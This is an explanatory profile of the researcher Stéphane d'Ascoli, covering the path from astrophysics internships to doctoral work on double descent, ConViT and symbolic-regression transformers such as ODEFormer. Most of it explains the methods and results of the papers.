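# Stéphane d'Ascoli: from physics at the École normale supérieure to machine learning research at Meta

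## Physics studies and the move to machine learning

Stéphane d'Ascoli is a French artificial intelligence researcher who trained in theoretical physics at the École normale supérieure (ENS), a selective institution of higher education and research in Paris. D'Ascoli then did a doctorate on the theory of deep learning, followed by research at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and at Meta. The latest evidence of a post is a May 2026 paper, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model that predicts human brain activity. The paper lists their affiliation as FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory (formerly Facebook AI Research), which has a site in Paris. D'Ascoli has also written popular science books in French.

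### A physicist's training

French students who aim at the country's most selective schools usually spend two years after the baccalauréat in preparatory classes at a lycée. For scientists, these classes consist of intensive mathematics, physics and chemistry. Students then take national competitive examinations, in which rank matters more than the mark because each school fills a fixed number of places from the top of its list. According to a CV from around the end of 2020, d'Ascoli attended preparatory classes at the Lycée Thiers in Marseille from 2013 to 2015 and placed sixth nationwide for entry to ENS in 2015. D'Ascoli completed a bachelor's degree in fundamental physics in 2016 and a master's in theoretical physics in 2018. For two years from September 2017, d'Ascoli also gave weekly oral examinations in physics to preparatory-class students at three lycées in and around Paris.

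D'Ascoli's early internships were in astrophysics. In June and July 2016, d'Ascoli worked at the Laboratoire d'Astrophysique de Marseille on cosmological simulations for BATMAN, a spectro-imager, which records a spectrum at each point of an image. Scott Noble and Manuela Campanelli supervised the second internship, from February to July 2017, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland and the Center for Computational Relativity and Gravitation in Rochester, New York. D'Ascoli's homepage describes this as work with NASA. The resulting paper lists d'Ascoli's addresses as Rochester and ENS, and the Rochester Institute of Technology funded d'Ascoli's share of the work.

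### Light from merging black holes

*Electromagnetic Emission from Supermassive Binary Black Holes Approaching Merger* appeared in *The Astrophysical Journal* in 2018, with d'Ascoli as first author. It is about the light that a pair of supermassive black holes should give off shortly before merging. Such black holes sit at the centres of galaxies and weigh millions to billions of times as much as the Sun. Ground-based detectors had by then picked up gravitational waves from much smaller pairs, but supermassive ones require detectors in space, which were still many years off. Ordinary telescopes might find them sooner if astronomers know what to look for. D'Ascoli, Noble and colleagues point out that searches until then had relied on qualitative guesses. One was that the light would vary periodically, but monitoring programmes rarely covered more than a few of the supposed cycles.

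Gas around a close pair of black holes forms a large disk that circles both. Inside the disk, the pair's gravity clears a gap, and narrow streams of gas cross it to feed a "mini-disk" around each black hole. The large disk, the streams and the mini-disks can all emit light, and the question was how much each contributes and at what wavelengths.

In the first of the calculation's two stages, the team took an existing simulation of magnetised gas moving through the curved and changing spacetime of two equal, non-spinning black holes. The black holes started 20 gravitational radii apart. The gravitational radius grows with mass, and for the total mass the team chose, a million Suns, this separation is about a fifth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and one orbit takes roughly 50 minutes.

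The second stage turned the gas into images and spectra by ray tracing. A program named Bothros places a virtual camera far away and follows light rays backwards from each pixel, bending them as general relativity requires. Going backwards saves a great deal of computing, since most light never reaches the camera. A ray ends when it leaves the simulated region, comes very close to a black hole's horizon, or meets gas too dense to see through. From that end point the program works forward again and adds up the light along the ray:

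$$\frac{dI}{d\lambda} = j - \alpha I$$

Here $I$ is the intensity of the light, $\lambda$ marks the position along the ray, $j$ is the light that the gas adds and $\alpha$ measures how strongly the gas removes light. The team assumed that opaque gas glows like any hot body, at a temperature set by the heat it must radiate. In their model, transparent gas emits hard X-rays, like the hot gas above the disks of single black holes.

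When gas fell in at about half the theoretical limit at which the pressure of the light would balance gravity, the system shone almost entirely in the ultraviolet, with only about 1% of the power emitted as hard X-rays. Some 65% of the power came from the large outer disk, which surprised the team, who had expected more from the mini-disks. Earlier theory had predicted a "notch" in the spectrum, a band of missing light corresponding to the gap, but it hardly appeared because streams flung back outwards had struck the inner edge of the large disk and heated it. The temperature therefore differed across the gap by a factor of only 1.25 to 2, against about 3 in the simple theory. A pair this close together then looks much like a single black hole, which is discouraging for observers. The notch might partly return for wider pairs or for black holes that spin fast.

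At an accretion rate 625 times lower, most of the gas is transparent and the camera can be placed at nearly any angle. When the orbit is viewed almost edge-on, each black hole in turn passes in front of the other, and its gravity focuses the light from behind. The light peaks twice per orbit, about every 25 minutes for a pair of this mass, and can be three times as bright as at other points of the orbit. This periodic signal appears only within about 20 degrees of the orbital plane, which covers about a third of pairs if they are oriented at random.

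The simulation covered only three orbits, too few for the gas to settle into a steady flow, which partly explains why the total light was a fifth of the expected level. The treatment of half-transparent gas also favours ultraviolet light over X-rays, so the 1% figure is probably too low. The brightening from lensing seems more reliable because it depends mainly on geometry. D'Ascoli and colleagues called the work a first step, and other researchers studying the same problem have since cited it in *Electromagnetic Signatures from Supermassive Binary Black Holes Approaching Merger* (2021).

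### From glasses to neural networks

In April 2018 d'Ascoli changed fields and began a new internship on the "loss landscape" of deep neural networks, with the physicist Giulio Biroli at ENS and the CEA research centre in Saclay.

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes the sum through a simple curve to the next layer. The weights are the network's main parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training starts from examples, say images $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$, and from a measure of error, the loss:

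$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the network's output on example $i$, and $\ell$ for the penalty for a wrong output. Training repeatedly computes the direction in which the loss falls most steeply and moves the parameters a small step that way. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for every parameter, often millions, and training as a walk downhill.

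Users want a network to generalise, which means performing well on data it was not trained on. A low loss on the training examples is only a means to that end. A network that has fitted the noise or accidental patterns in its examples does worse on new data. This failure is called overfitting.

Physicists had been studying landscapes of this kind in glasses for decades. In a glass, unlike a crystal, the atoms are stuck in a disordered arrangement. The energy depends on all their positions at once and has a huge number of valleys, in which a cooling liquid can get trapped. Nobody can follow every atom, so physicists study how a typical disordered sample behaves when it is very large. This approach carries over fairly directly to machine learning, with parameters in place of atomic positions, the loss in place of the energy, and the randomness of the training data as the disorder.

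Ganguli, Lucibello and Zecchina (2023), in *Neural networks*, trace the study of artificial networks as disordered systems to the 1980s, starting with John Hopfield's model of associative memory and the perceptron, a classifier made of a single artificial neuron. To study generalisation, theorists trained a second network on random inputs labelled by a "teacher" network. Because they knew the teacher's rule exactly, they could calculate the second network's error on new data.

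The main tool for the calculation, the replica method, came from the physics of disordered magnets. The typical behaviour of a disordered system depends on the average of $\log Z$, where $Z$ is a sum over all the system's possible states, and this average is usually very hard to compute. The average of $Z^n$, which describes $n$ copies of the system sharing the same disorder, is often manageable. The method works it out for whole numbers of copies and then lets $n$ shrink to zero:

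$$\mathbb{E}[\log Z] = \lim_{n \to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z^n] - 1}{n}$$

The analogy is limited, though, because the energy of a glass is of interest in itself, whereas two sets of network parameters can both bring the training loss to zero and still perform very differently on new data. A map of the landscape therefore does not by itself explain generalisation. D'Ascoli's doctorate came to centre on this gap. On his homepage, he describes the question as how deep networks generalise "despite being heavily overparametrized", that is, despite having more parameters than they need to fit their training data exactly.

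The institutional setting also helped. According to the Prairie Institute's *BIROLI Giulio*, Biroli was a research director at CEA's theoretical physics institute from 2002 and became professor of theoretical physics at ENS in 2018. He was also a principal investigator in the Simons Collaboration on Cracking the Glass Problem, an international network of physicists, and the internship was part of that collaboration. The network's membership page, *Collaborators*, describes members applying the same tools to a range of problems. Félix Roy, another of Biroli's students, worked on ecosystems with random interactions. Others studied packings of soft spheres or networks of springs, and Mario Geiger worked on neural networks with Matthieu Wyart at EPFL. Geiger, Wyart, Biroli and d'Ascoli were soon writing papers together.

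Botao Li also combined the two subjects at the ENS physics laboratory. Li's thesis, defended in December 2022, includes case studies on hard disks in statistical physics and on deep learning (LPENS, 2025).

### The doctorate and later posts

Between April and August 2019 d'Ascoli took a more applied internship at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and Snips, a Paris company that made voice assistants. Supervised by Marc Lelarge and Alice Coucke, he worked on generating text with variational autoencoders. This type of model learns to compress a sentence into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the sentence from them. Training also keeps those numbers close to a simple random distribution, so the model can turn randomly drawn numbers into new sentences. A voice assistant has to recognise many phrasings of the same request, and the generated sentences can add to its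 training examples. The team published its code and, in 2020, a conference paper. That autumn d'Ascoli assisted Lelarge in teaching the graduate course on deep learning at ENS.

Sources differ on when d'Ascoli's doctorate began. The homepage and the Simons network's page give 2018, while the CV gives 2019 and lists 2018–19 as a "pre-Ph.D." year with Biroli. The subject in both periods was "theory of deep learning from a theoretical physics point of view", so the research goes back to 2018. In 2019, Levent Sagun of Facebook AI Research, who had already worked with Biroli and d'Ascoli on loss landscapes, joined as a second supervisor. Meta AI's profile of d'Ascoli from the doctoral years describes a resident PhD student at the company's Paris laboratory, with interests in computer vision, deep learning theory and biologically plausible learning.

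In his doctoral work, d'Ascoli used statistical mechanics to study when and why simple models overfit. He also compared network designs, including the transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots. For each part of its input, such as a word in a sentence, a transformer uses attention to compute how much every other part should count and mixes in their information accordingly.

ML Anthology's page on d'Ascoli lists two 2024 conference papers he wrote with Alexander Mathis of EPFL, one on equations and one on animal behaviour. It also lists papers from 2024 and 2025 with Jean-Rémi King, who leads Meta's team on the brain and AI.

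| Dates | Post or degree | Place | Supervisors or close colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | Preparatory classes | Lycée Thiers, Marseille | |
| 2015–2016 | Bachelor's degree, fundamental physics | ENS | |
| June–July 2016 | Internship, cosmological simulations | Laboratoire d'Astrophysique de Marseille | C. Schimd |
| 2016–2018 | Master's degree, theoretical physics | ENS | |
| February–July 2017 | Internship, black hole mergers | NASA Goddard and Rochester | Scott Noble, Manuela Campanelli |
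| April–July 2018 | Internship, loss landscapes | ENS and CEA Saclay | Giulio Biroli |
| 2018–2019 | "Pre-Ph.D." year | ENS | Giulio Biroli |
| April–August 2019 | Internship, text generation | Inria and Snips, Paris | Marc Lelarge, Alice Coucke |
| From 2019 | Doctorate, theory of deep learning | ENS and Facebook AI Research, Paris | Giulio Biroli, Levent Sagun |
| After the doctorate | Research | EPFL, Lausanne | Alexander Mathis |
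| May 2026 (latest record) | Research on models of brain activity | FAIR at Meta | Jean-Rémi King |

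## Doctoral research on why large neural networks generalise

A model with too few parameters misses the real pattern in the data, an error called bias. A model with too many overfits, so a different training sample would have produced a different model, a problem called variance. Because bias falls and variance rises as a model grows, classical statistics predicts that the error on new data will fall and then rise in a U shape. Neural networks are often far past the bottom of the U, with enough parameters to fit even randomly assigned labels, yet they predict well when the labels are real.

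D'Ascoli's first three doctoral papers on this puzzle were group work. Mario Geiger and Stefano Spigler of EPFL were joint first authors of two papers on "jamming". Geiger and Arthur Jacot led the third, on scaling, with d'Ascoli sixth of nine authors. D'Ascoli was first author of the four later papers below, one of them jointly with Maria Refinetti, and began the work on symbolic regression at FAIR during the same years. Below, $N$ is the number of training examples and $P$ is the number of parameters, though the three group papers use the letters the other way round.

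### Packing particles and fitting data

Soft particles in a box can avoid each other at low density, and their energy is then zero. Above a critical density some must overlap however one arranges them, and the packing turns solid. Physicists call this jamming. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, argued that training a network is a problem of the same kind. Their networks sorted examples into two classes, labelled $y_i = \pm 1$, with a loss known as the hinge loss:

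$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, \Delta_i)^2, \qquad \Delta_i = \epsilon - y_i f(x_i)$$

An example adds nothing to the loss once the network classifies it correctly by a margin $\epsilon$. The energy of a particle packing has the same form as this loss, with $\Delta$ as the overlap between two particles. The ratio $N/P$ corresponds to the particles' density.

The analogy gives a reason why large networks do not get stuck at a poor solution. Training can get stuck only where every downhill direction is blocked, and each unsatisfied example blocks at most one direction. The most common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. In networks of such units, about half of the $P$ directions would lead downhill if nothing blocked them, and kinks in the loss surface block up to a quarter of all directions. For training to get stuck,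 the $N$ examples must block the rest, at least $P/4$, which is impossible when $P$ exceeds $4N$. The argument is not a proof, since it relies partly on measured fractions, and it gives only an upper limit on the number of parameters needed. In experiments with random data, networks could fit everything with roughly one parameter for every 2.8 examples, and their depth made little difference.

At the transition, the number of unsatisfied examples per parameter jumped from zero to about 0.75. The corresponding number is exactly one for spheres but lower for ellipses, so deep networks jam like ellipses. As a result, their loss landscape has many flat directions near the transition.

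Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, studied the error on new data, or test error. They trained networks of different sizes to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection as odd or even. As the networks grew, the test error fell, rose to a sharp peak where they could just fit every training example, and then slowly fell again. Researchers call the location of the peak the interpolation threshold and the whole curve double descent. Overfitting was severe only near the threshold, and the peak vanished when the team evaluated each network at its best point in training rather than at the end. Fitting the digits also took far fewer parameters than fitting random data, and the threshold rose more slowly than the number of examples. The counting argument does not predict where the threshold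 lies for structured data like this.

### Why the error falls again

Jamming locates the peak but does not explain why still larger networks improve. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, traced the improvement to the random values from which training starts. Two networks of the same size, trained on the same data from different starting values, give somewhat different outputs. If $f_P$ is one network's output and $\bar f_P$ the average over many starts, the theory gives

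$$\|f_P - \bar f_P\| \sim P^{-1/4}, \qquad \varepsilon_P - \varepsilon_\infty \sim P^{-1/2}$$

where $\varepsilon_P$ is the test error and $\varepsilon_\infty$ its value for an extremely large network.

The first exponent follows from the number of neurons in each layer, $h$, because $P$ grows as $h^2$. The neural tangent kernel, a sum over neurons, determines how much a correction on one example changes the output on another. Its random fluctuations shrink as $1/\sqrt{h}$, or $P^{-1/4}$, and so do those of the trained output. The exponent doubles for the test error because small shifts of the boundary between the classes go in both directions and largely cancel, leaving an effect proportional to their square.

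This description fails close to the threshold $P^*$. A network with barely enough parameters can reach the required margin only by scaling up its whole output, which grows as $(P-P^*)^{-1}$. The random differences between networks grow too, and the error peaks.

If chance differences cause the extra error, averaging should remove it. When the team averaged the outputs of 20 networks, the test error was nearly constant beyond the threshold. The evidence for the exponents is weaker. When the team fitted the exponent for the effect of these differences on the error, they got −0.42 instead of −1/2, and they needed a correction term to match theory and measurement. They recommended averaging several medium-sized networks instead of training one huge one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 20 averaged convolutional networks of moderate width reached 80.7% accuracy, compared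 with about 77.5% for the widest single networks.

### Splitting the error into its sources

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, replaced these scaling arguments with a calculation in a simpler model, known as random features:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} a_i\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_i \cdot x}{\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is an input made of $D$ numbers and $\sigma$ is the ReLU, the function that each unit applies. The first-layer weights $\theta_i$ are random, and training adjusts only the $a_i$. The model stands in for a network in the "lazy" regime, where training hardly changes the parameters. The labels follow a linear rule with added noise.

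The team used the replica method to compute the error when $N$, $P$ and $D$ are very large and their ratios stay fixed. The method is not rigorous, but its results closely matched simulations with only 200 input dimensions. The table gives the four parts of the test error when training barely penalises large weights.

| Part of the error | Source | At $P = N$ | As $P$ grows further | Averaging $K$ networks |
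|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | Random errors in the training labels | Diverges | Falls to a floor | Cuts the excess above a floor by a factor of $K$ |
| Initialisation variance | Random first-layer weights | Diverges | Falls to zero | Divides it by $K$ |
| Sampling variance | Choice of training inputs | Stays finite | Constant | No effect |
| Bias | What remains after averaging over all three | Stays finite | Constant | No effect |

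The "double trouble" of the title refers to the two variances that diverge. At $P = N$ the model has exactly one way to fit the data, and it must fit both the label noise and the part of the random features that does not match the linear rule. With more features, the effects of both average out. The bias stays constant beyond the threshold, so in this model a larger network is no better at representing the true rule, but its predictions vary less. Song Mei and Andrea Montanari had earlier found that the bias diverges too, but their definition of bias included the initialisation variance.

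Averaging infinitely many networks removes the peak entirely and gives a lower test error than a single network with the best possible penalty on large weights. Doubling the size of a network moves the threshold, so averaging two networks of the original size works better for some dataset sizes, while the larger network works better when data are plentiful. Averaging also takes less computation, because fitting the two networks involves inverting two $P \times P$ matrices rather than one $2P \times 2P$ matrix.

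### Two peaks

Peaks can also appear when the model stays the same and the dataset grows. Statisticians had known for decades that linear regression has a peak where the number of examples equals the input dimension, $N = D$. Neural networks have a peak near $N = P$, and researchers often treated the two as the same. In *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) showed that they are different and that one model can have both. According to his CV, d'Ascoli presented the paper as a spotlight at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in December 2020.

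Take a random features model with $D = 100$ input dimensions and $P = 1{,}000$ parameters. Let $\sigma$ be the S-shaped function tanh, and let the noise in the labels have five times the variance of the signal. As examples accumulate, the test error peaks at $N = 100$ and again at $N = 1{,}000$. On the way up to the second peak, more data makes the predictions worse. To see why there are two, one can replace each feature, when the model is large, by a linear part and a part that behaves like random noise $w_i$:

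$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_i \cdot x}{\sqrt{D}}\right) \;\to\; \sqrt{\zeta}\,\frac{\theta_i \cdot x}{\sqrt{D}} + \sqrt{\eta - \zeta}\; w_i$$

The ratio $r = \zeta/\eta$ measures how close $\sigma$ is to a straight line. It is 1 for a line, about 0.92 for tanh, 0.5 for the ReLU and 0 for the absolute value.

The linear parts of the 1,000 features are mixtures of the same 100 inputs, so together they form a linear rule with 100 coefficients. At $N = 100$ this rule has just enough coefficients to fit the noise in 100 labels, and they become large. Only label noise causes this "linear peak". The peak stays fairly low because the noise-like parts of the features, which still have many unused directions, restrain the fit.

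At $N = 1{,}000$ the examples determine all 1,000 trained weights exactly. Some combinations of features hardly vary across the examples, and fitting the labels through them takes very large weights. Because the result depends heavily on the random first layer as well as on the label noise, this "nonlinear peak" remains even with perfect labels.

Averaging ten models or penalising large weights flattens the nonlinear peak but barely affects the linear one. In neural networks trained step by step, the linear peak forms early and the nonlinear one late, because training is slow along directions in which the data hardly vary. In the calculations, triple descent, with both peaks visible, occurred only when the noise exceeded the signal and $r$ was above about 0.8. The nonlinear peak dominates with the ReLU.

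### What the simplified models leave out

The random features model's largest omission is feature learning, because its first layer never changes, whereas real networks learn their own features. The model also uses random, unstructured inputs and an exact fitting procedure, while real networks are usually trained in noisy steps on small batches of data.

To test how much this matters, d'Ascoli and colleagues trained five-layer networks on simplified CIFAR-10 images for *Double Trouble*. Close to the lazy regime, the average of 20 networks had a flat error curve beyond the threshold, as predicted. Further from that regime, the error of the average dipped near the threshold and then rose with network size. The team suggested that this was due to feature learning, which the theory does not cover. *Triple Descent* reports both peaks in their usual places when the random features model was given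 MNIST digits. But full networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 data overfitted over a broad range below $N = D$, and the nonlinear peak moved during training. The causes of the peaks probably carry over to real networks better than their exact positions do.

Recent work mostly accepts the explanation through variance but treats double descent as less important. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as largely a variance effect, compatible with the classical split of error, and warns that it does not always make larger models better. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that double descent is neither new nor specific to deep learning, since physicists described it some three decades earlier and linear models show it too. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) makes a point that may matter more to practitioners,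 which is that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. Common practices such as early stopping suppress it, as Spigler and colleagues had already seen on MNIST. The same paper credits research on double descent with leading to useful methods and theory.

The size of the effect varies greatly between set-ups. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that accuracy on MNIST rose from 95.4% at the threshold to 96.9% far beyond it, while the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 rose from about 27.6% to 72.0%. The choice of loss function also changes the curve, according to *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025).

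A complete theory is still missing. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still describes the threshold as the point where a network can first satisfy all its constraints. It describes the peak as rigorously understood in solvable models such as random features, but the situation in deep networks as more complex. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) also describes the general cause as not well understood. With 20% of the labels corrupted, however, its experiments give a familiar result. Single networks show the peak, but the average over networks sampled by a noisy form of training does not.

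### Building assumptions into the network

The theory so far covers the number of parameters in a network but not their arrangement. The second strand of the doctorate, as d'Ascoli describes it on his homepage, concerned inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into a network's design before training. In a fully connected network, every unit receives every pixel of an image through a separate weight. A convolutional network has two assumptions about images built in. Each unit takes input only from a small neighbourhood, and units at different positions share the same weights, because an edge or a corner looks much the same anywhere in a picture.

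A convolutional network is mathematically a fully connected one in which most weights are zero and many others are equal. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) used this fact to find out when during training the assumptions matter. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs (passes through the data), reaching about 72% accuracy. At various points they copied it into a fully connected network that computes the same function, then continued training with all weights free to change.

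An ordinary fully connected network reached only 55% to 57.5%. A copy made before training reached about 62.5%, so the convolutional arrangement helps even when its weights are still random. Copies made after about 20 epochs did best and outperformed the convolutional network. The assumptions thus mattered most early in training, when they led to a good region of the landscape that an unconstrained network does not find. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, also concluded that standard training has difficulty reaching such regions.

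The freed networks stayed close to where they had started. Weights outside the original neighbourhoods made up at most 8% of the total weight magnitude, compared with about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. These extra weights learned faint silhouettes of objects and were useless alone, but improved accuracy when combined with the convolutional part. The method has little practical use because the fully connected copy can take up several orders of magnitude more memory.

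### ConViT

d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, applied the idea to vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and apply attention to them. They assume little about images and therefore usually need a great deal of data. ConViT starts out similar to a convolutional network and can abandon that behaviour during training. In ten of its twelve layers, patch $i$ attends to patch $j$ with weight

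$$A_{ij} = \big(1-\sigma(\lambda)\big)\,\mathrm{softmax}_j\big(Q_i \cdot K_j\big) + \sigma(\lambda)\,\mathrm{softmax}_j\big(v \cdot r_{ij}\big)$$

The first term compares the content of the two patches, using lists of numbers $Q_i$ and $K_j$ computed from them. The second depends only on the patches' relative position $r_{ij}$, and $v$ sets where attention is focused and how narrowly. The softmax function turns scores into positive shares that add up to one. The gate $\sigma(\lambda) = 1/(1+e^{-\lambda})$ takes a value between 0 and 1.

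Each layer has several attention "heads" that work in parallel, each with its own $\lambda$ and $v$. At the start, every head focuses on a different neighbouring position, so nine heads imitate a convolution over a 3 × 3 block. All gates begin at $\lambda = 1$, which gives position about 73% of the weight. It is important to apply softmax to the two terms separately, because when the team added the scores first, the sharply focused position scores left the content with little influence.

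The baseline was DeiT, a vision transformer that Hugo Touvron and others had tuned to train on only ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the share of test images for which each model's top answer was correct.

| Version | Parameters, DeiT / ConViT (millions) | DeiT accuracy | ConViT accuracy | Images per second, DeiT / ConViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 6 / 6 | 72.2% | 73.1% | 1,442 / 734 |
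| Small | 22 / 27 | 79.8% | 81.3% | 587 / 305 |
| Small+ | 48 / 48 | 79.0% | 82.2% | 480 / 382 |
| Base | 86 / 86 | 81.8% | 82.4% | 187 / 141 |

ConViT was more accurate than DeiT at every size but also slower, and the small ConViT had more parameters than the small DeiT. The Small+ comparison is fairer because both models have the same number of heads and parameters. The Small+ ConViT was also more accurate than the base DeiT and processed twice as many images per second.

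ConViT's advantage was much larger with little data. With only 5% of the training images, the small ConViT reached 47.8% accuracy and DeiT 34.8%. With all the images, the gap in the same experiment was 1.5 points. An inductive bias helps a network most when it has few examples to learn from, which fits the earlier convolution experiment.

After training, the gates in layers 6 to 10 had closed almost completely, so these layers relied on content, while some heads in the first five still used position. The convolutional start explained only part of the gains. With 10% of the data, Small+ reached 59.7% accuracy, against 47.8% for DeiT. A version with position-based attention but no convolutional start or trainable gate reached 54.6%. In another test, on the full dataset, the team froze the attention in the first ten layers at its convolutional starting point and trained the rest of the network.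 Accuracy was 78.6%, close to DeiT's 79.1%, which led them to ask whether attention was really the key to the success of vision transformers.

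## Research at Meta and EPFL on equations and brain activity

At FAIR, towards the end of the doctorate, d'Ascoli took up symbolic regression, which looks for an explicit formula that explains the observations. People can read such a formula, check it and try it out under new conditions. Scientists may learn little from a neural network, even one that predicts well, because its rule is spread over millions of parameters.

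The usual method is genetic programming. A program generates a population of candidate formulas, keeps those that fit best, changes them at random and repeats. The search is slow because the program must also fit the constants in the candidates in each round. It also has to start over with every new dataset.

### Teaching a transformer to write formulas

In 2022 d'Ascoli, Pierre-Alexandre Kamienny, Guillaume Lample and François Charton published two papers that use a trained transformer instead of the search. The transformer takes numbers as input, rather than images as in ConViT, and outputs a formula.

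Both papers use the same method. A generator builds a random formula as a tree, with operations such as addition or cosine at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. A computer then evaluates the formula to produce data. The transformer receives only the data and learns to write out the formula symbol by symbol. The generator can supply as many examples as training needs, and almost none are repeated, so the transformer cannot succeed by memorising them. Nearly all the computing happens during training, so finding a formula for a new dataset afterwards takes little time.

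d'Ascoli, Kamienny and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences*, applied the recipe to number puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. In the sequence 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 the differences grow by one each time, so the rule is $u_n = u_{n-1} + n$. On newly generated integer sequences with up to ten operations, the model's formula gave the next ten terms correctly in 78.4% of cases.

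Sequences that mathematicians had collected were much harder. The team took 10,000 sequences labelled "easy" in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, gave the model 15 terms of each and asked for the next ten. It succeeded on 19.2%, while two functions built into the Mathematica software managed 14.8% and 12.0%. With 25 terms, its lead over the better Mathematica function narrowed, with scores of 21.3% and 19.5%. A second transformer, which predicted the numbers without a formula, did best, with 27.4% from 15 terms, although it had done worse than the formula model on the generated sequences. The team attributes this to the many sequences in the encyclopedia, such as the primes, that do not follow a formula the model could write.

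The model also had trouble with constants. It could write only small whole numbers and a few special constants such as $\pi$, and had to build any other number from these. This sometimes worked well, as when it produced $\pi^2/6$ from data based on 1.64493, but measurements seldom involve numbers with such simple expressions.

*End-to-end symbolic regression with transformers* (Kamienny, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2022) therefore had the transformer predict constants as decimal numbers. Earlier neural methods had predicted only a skeleton, such as $\cos(ax+b)$, and left $a$ and $b$ to a numerical optimiser, which can settle on poor values even when the skeleton is right. In one example, the target was $\sin(10x)\,e^{0.1y}$. The transformer predicted $\sin(9.9x)\,e^{0.1y}$, and an optimiser that started from those constants found the exact answer. Starting from random constants, the optimiser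 ended at $-\sin(0.095x)\,e^{0.27y}$.

The new model handled up to ten input variables, compared with three for earlier transformers of this type. On SRBench, a standard collection of test problems, it came close to the accuracy of the best genetic programming methods. Kamienny and colleagues say in their summary that it was several orders of magnitude faster, but beside the chart comparing the methods they say "at least an order of magnitude".

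### ODEFormer

A rule that gives each term of a sequence from earlier ones is a step-by-step version of a differential equation, which gives the rate at which something changes from its present state. The sequence paper named differential equations as the natural next step, and d'Ascoli took that step at EPFL with d'Ascoli, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *ODEFormer*. Alexander Mathis and Philippe Schwaller of EPFL were among the co-authors, and EPFL's AI4science programme funded d'Ascoli's part. The task is to find $f$ in

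$$\dot{x} = f(x)$$

where $x$ is a list of quantities, such as the numbers of predators and prey in a forest, and $\dot x$ is how fast each one changes. The data consist of a single trajectory, meaning measurements of $x$ at a series of times. Most competing methods first estimate $\dot x$ from the differences between neighbouring measurements, which goes badly when these are noisy or unevenly spaced. ODEFormer skips this estimate and goes from the trajectory directly to the equations.

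To make the training data, the team generated random systems of up to six equations and solved each numerically from a random starting point, at 50 to 200 points in time. They threw out every solution in which a quantity grew beyond 100, and 90% of those that quickly settled to a constant, which would otherwise have crowded out the more interesting ones. Then they added up to 10% noise and deleted up to half of the points so that the model would learn to handle imperfect measurements.

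A transformer works with a fixed vocabulary of symbols, or tokens, but there are infinitely many numbers. ODEFormer rounds each number to four significant digits and splits it into a sign, a whole number from 0 to 9999 and a power of ten. The number 2.4242 becomes "+", "2424" and "E-3", and the formula $\cos(2.4242x)$ takes six tokens: cos, mul, +, 2424, E-3, x. A vocabulary of 10,203 tokens covers every number within the allowed range of powers. The team also tried more compact encodings, which worked less well.

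The network has 86 million parameters, which is small compared with language models. Four layers process the trajectory and sixteen generate the equations. For each problem, the network generates 50 candidate systems, and a program solves them and keeps the one whose solution is closest to the data.

The only existing benchmark for this task contained seven systems, all with two variables. The team built a larger one, ODEBench, with 63 systems of one to four variables, drawn mostly from models of real phenomena in a textbook by the mathematician Steven Strogatz. They counted a prediction as correct if it explained more than 90% of the variation in the true trajectory. ODEFormer had the highest average accuracy among nine methods on both benchmarks. PySR, a genetic programming tool, occasionally did better on very clean data, but ODEFormer's lead grew as the data got worse. ODEFormer took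 seconds to run, while all but one of the other methods took minutes.

In a harder test, the equations had to work from a different starting point. Accuracy fell by about half for ODEFormer and every other method, so about half of the apparently correct systems had reproduced the observed trajectory without being the true law. One trajectory visits only some of the possible states, and many different equations can agree on those states and disagree elsewhere. D'Ascoli's doctoral work had studied this gap between fitting and generalising. A readable formula does not close the gap, but it makes the error easier to find, since anyone can solve the equations for new conditions and compare the result with an experiment. D'Ascoli and colleagues therefore describe ODEFormer as a generator of hypotheses.

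The model also needs every relevant quantity to appear in the data, but a chemist, for example, often cannot measure the short-lived intermediates of a reaction. It uses only one trajectory at a time, and early attempts to combine several did not help. All the methods struggled with the four chaotic systems in ODEBench. Better results were reported in 2025 for a later system, Al-Khwarizmi.

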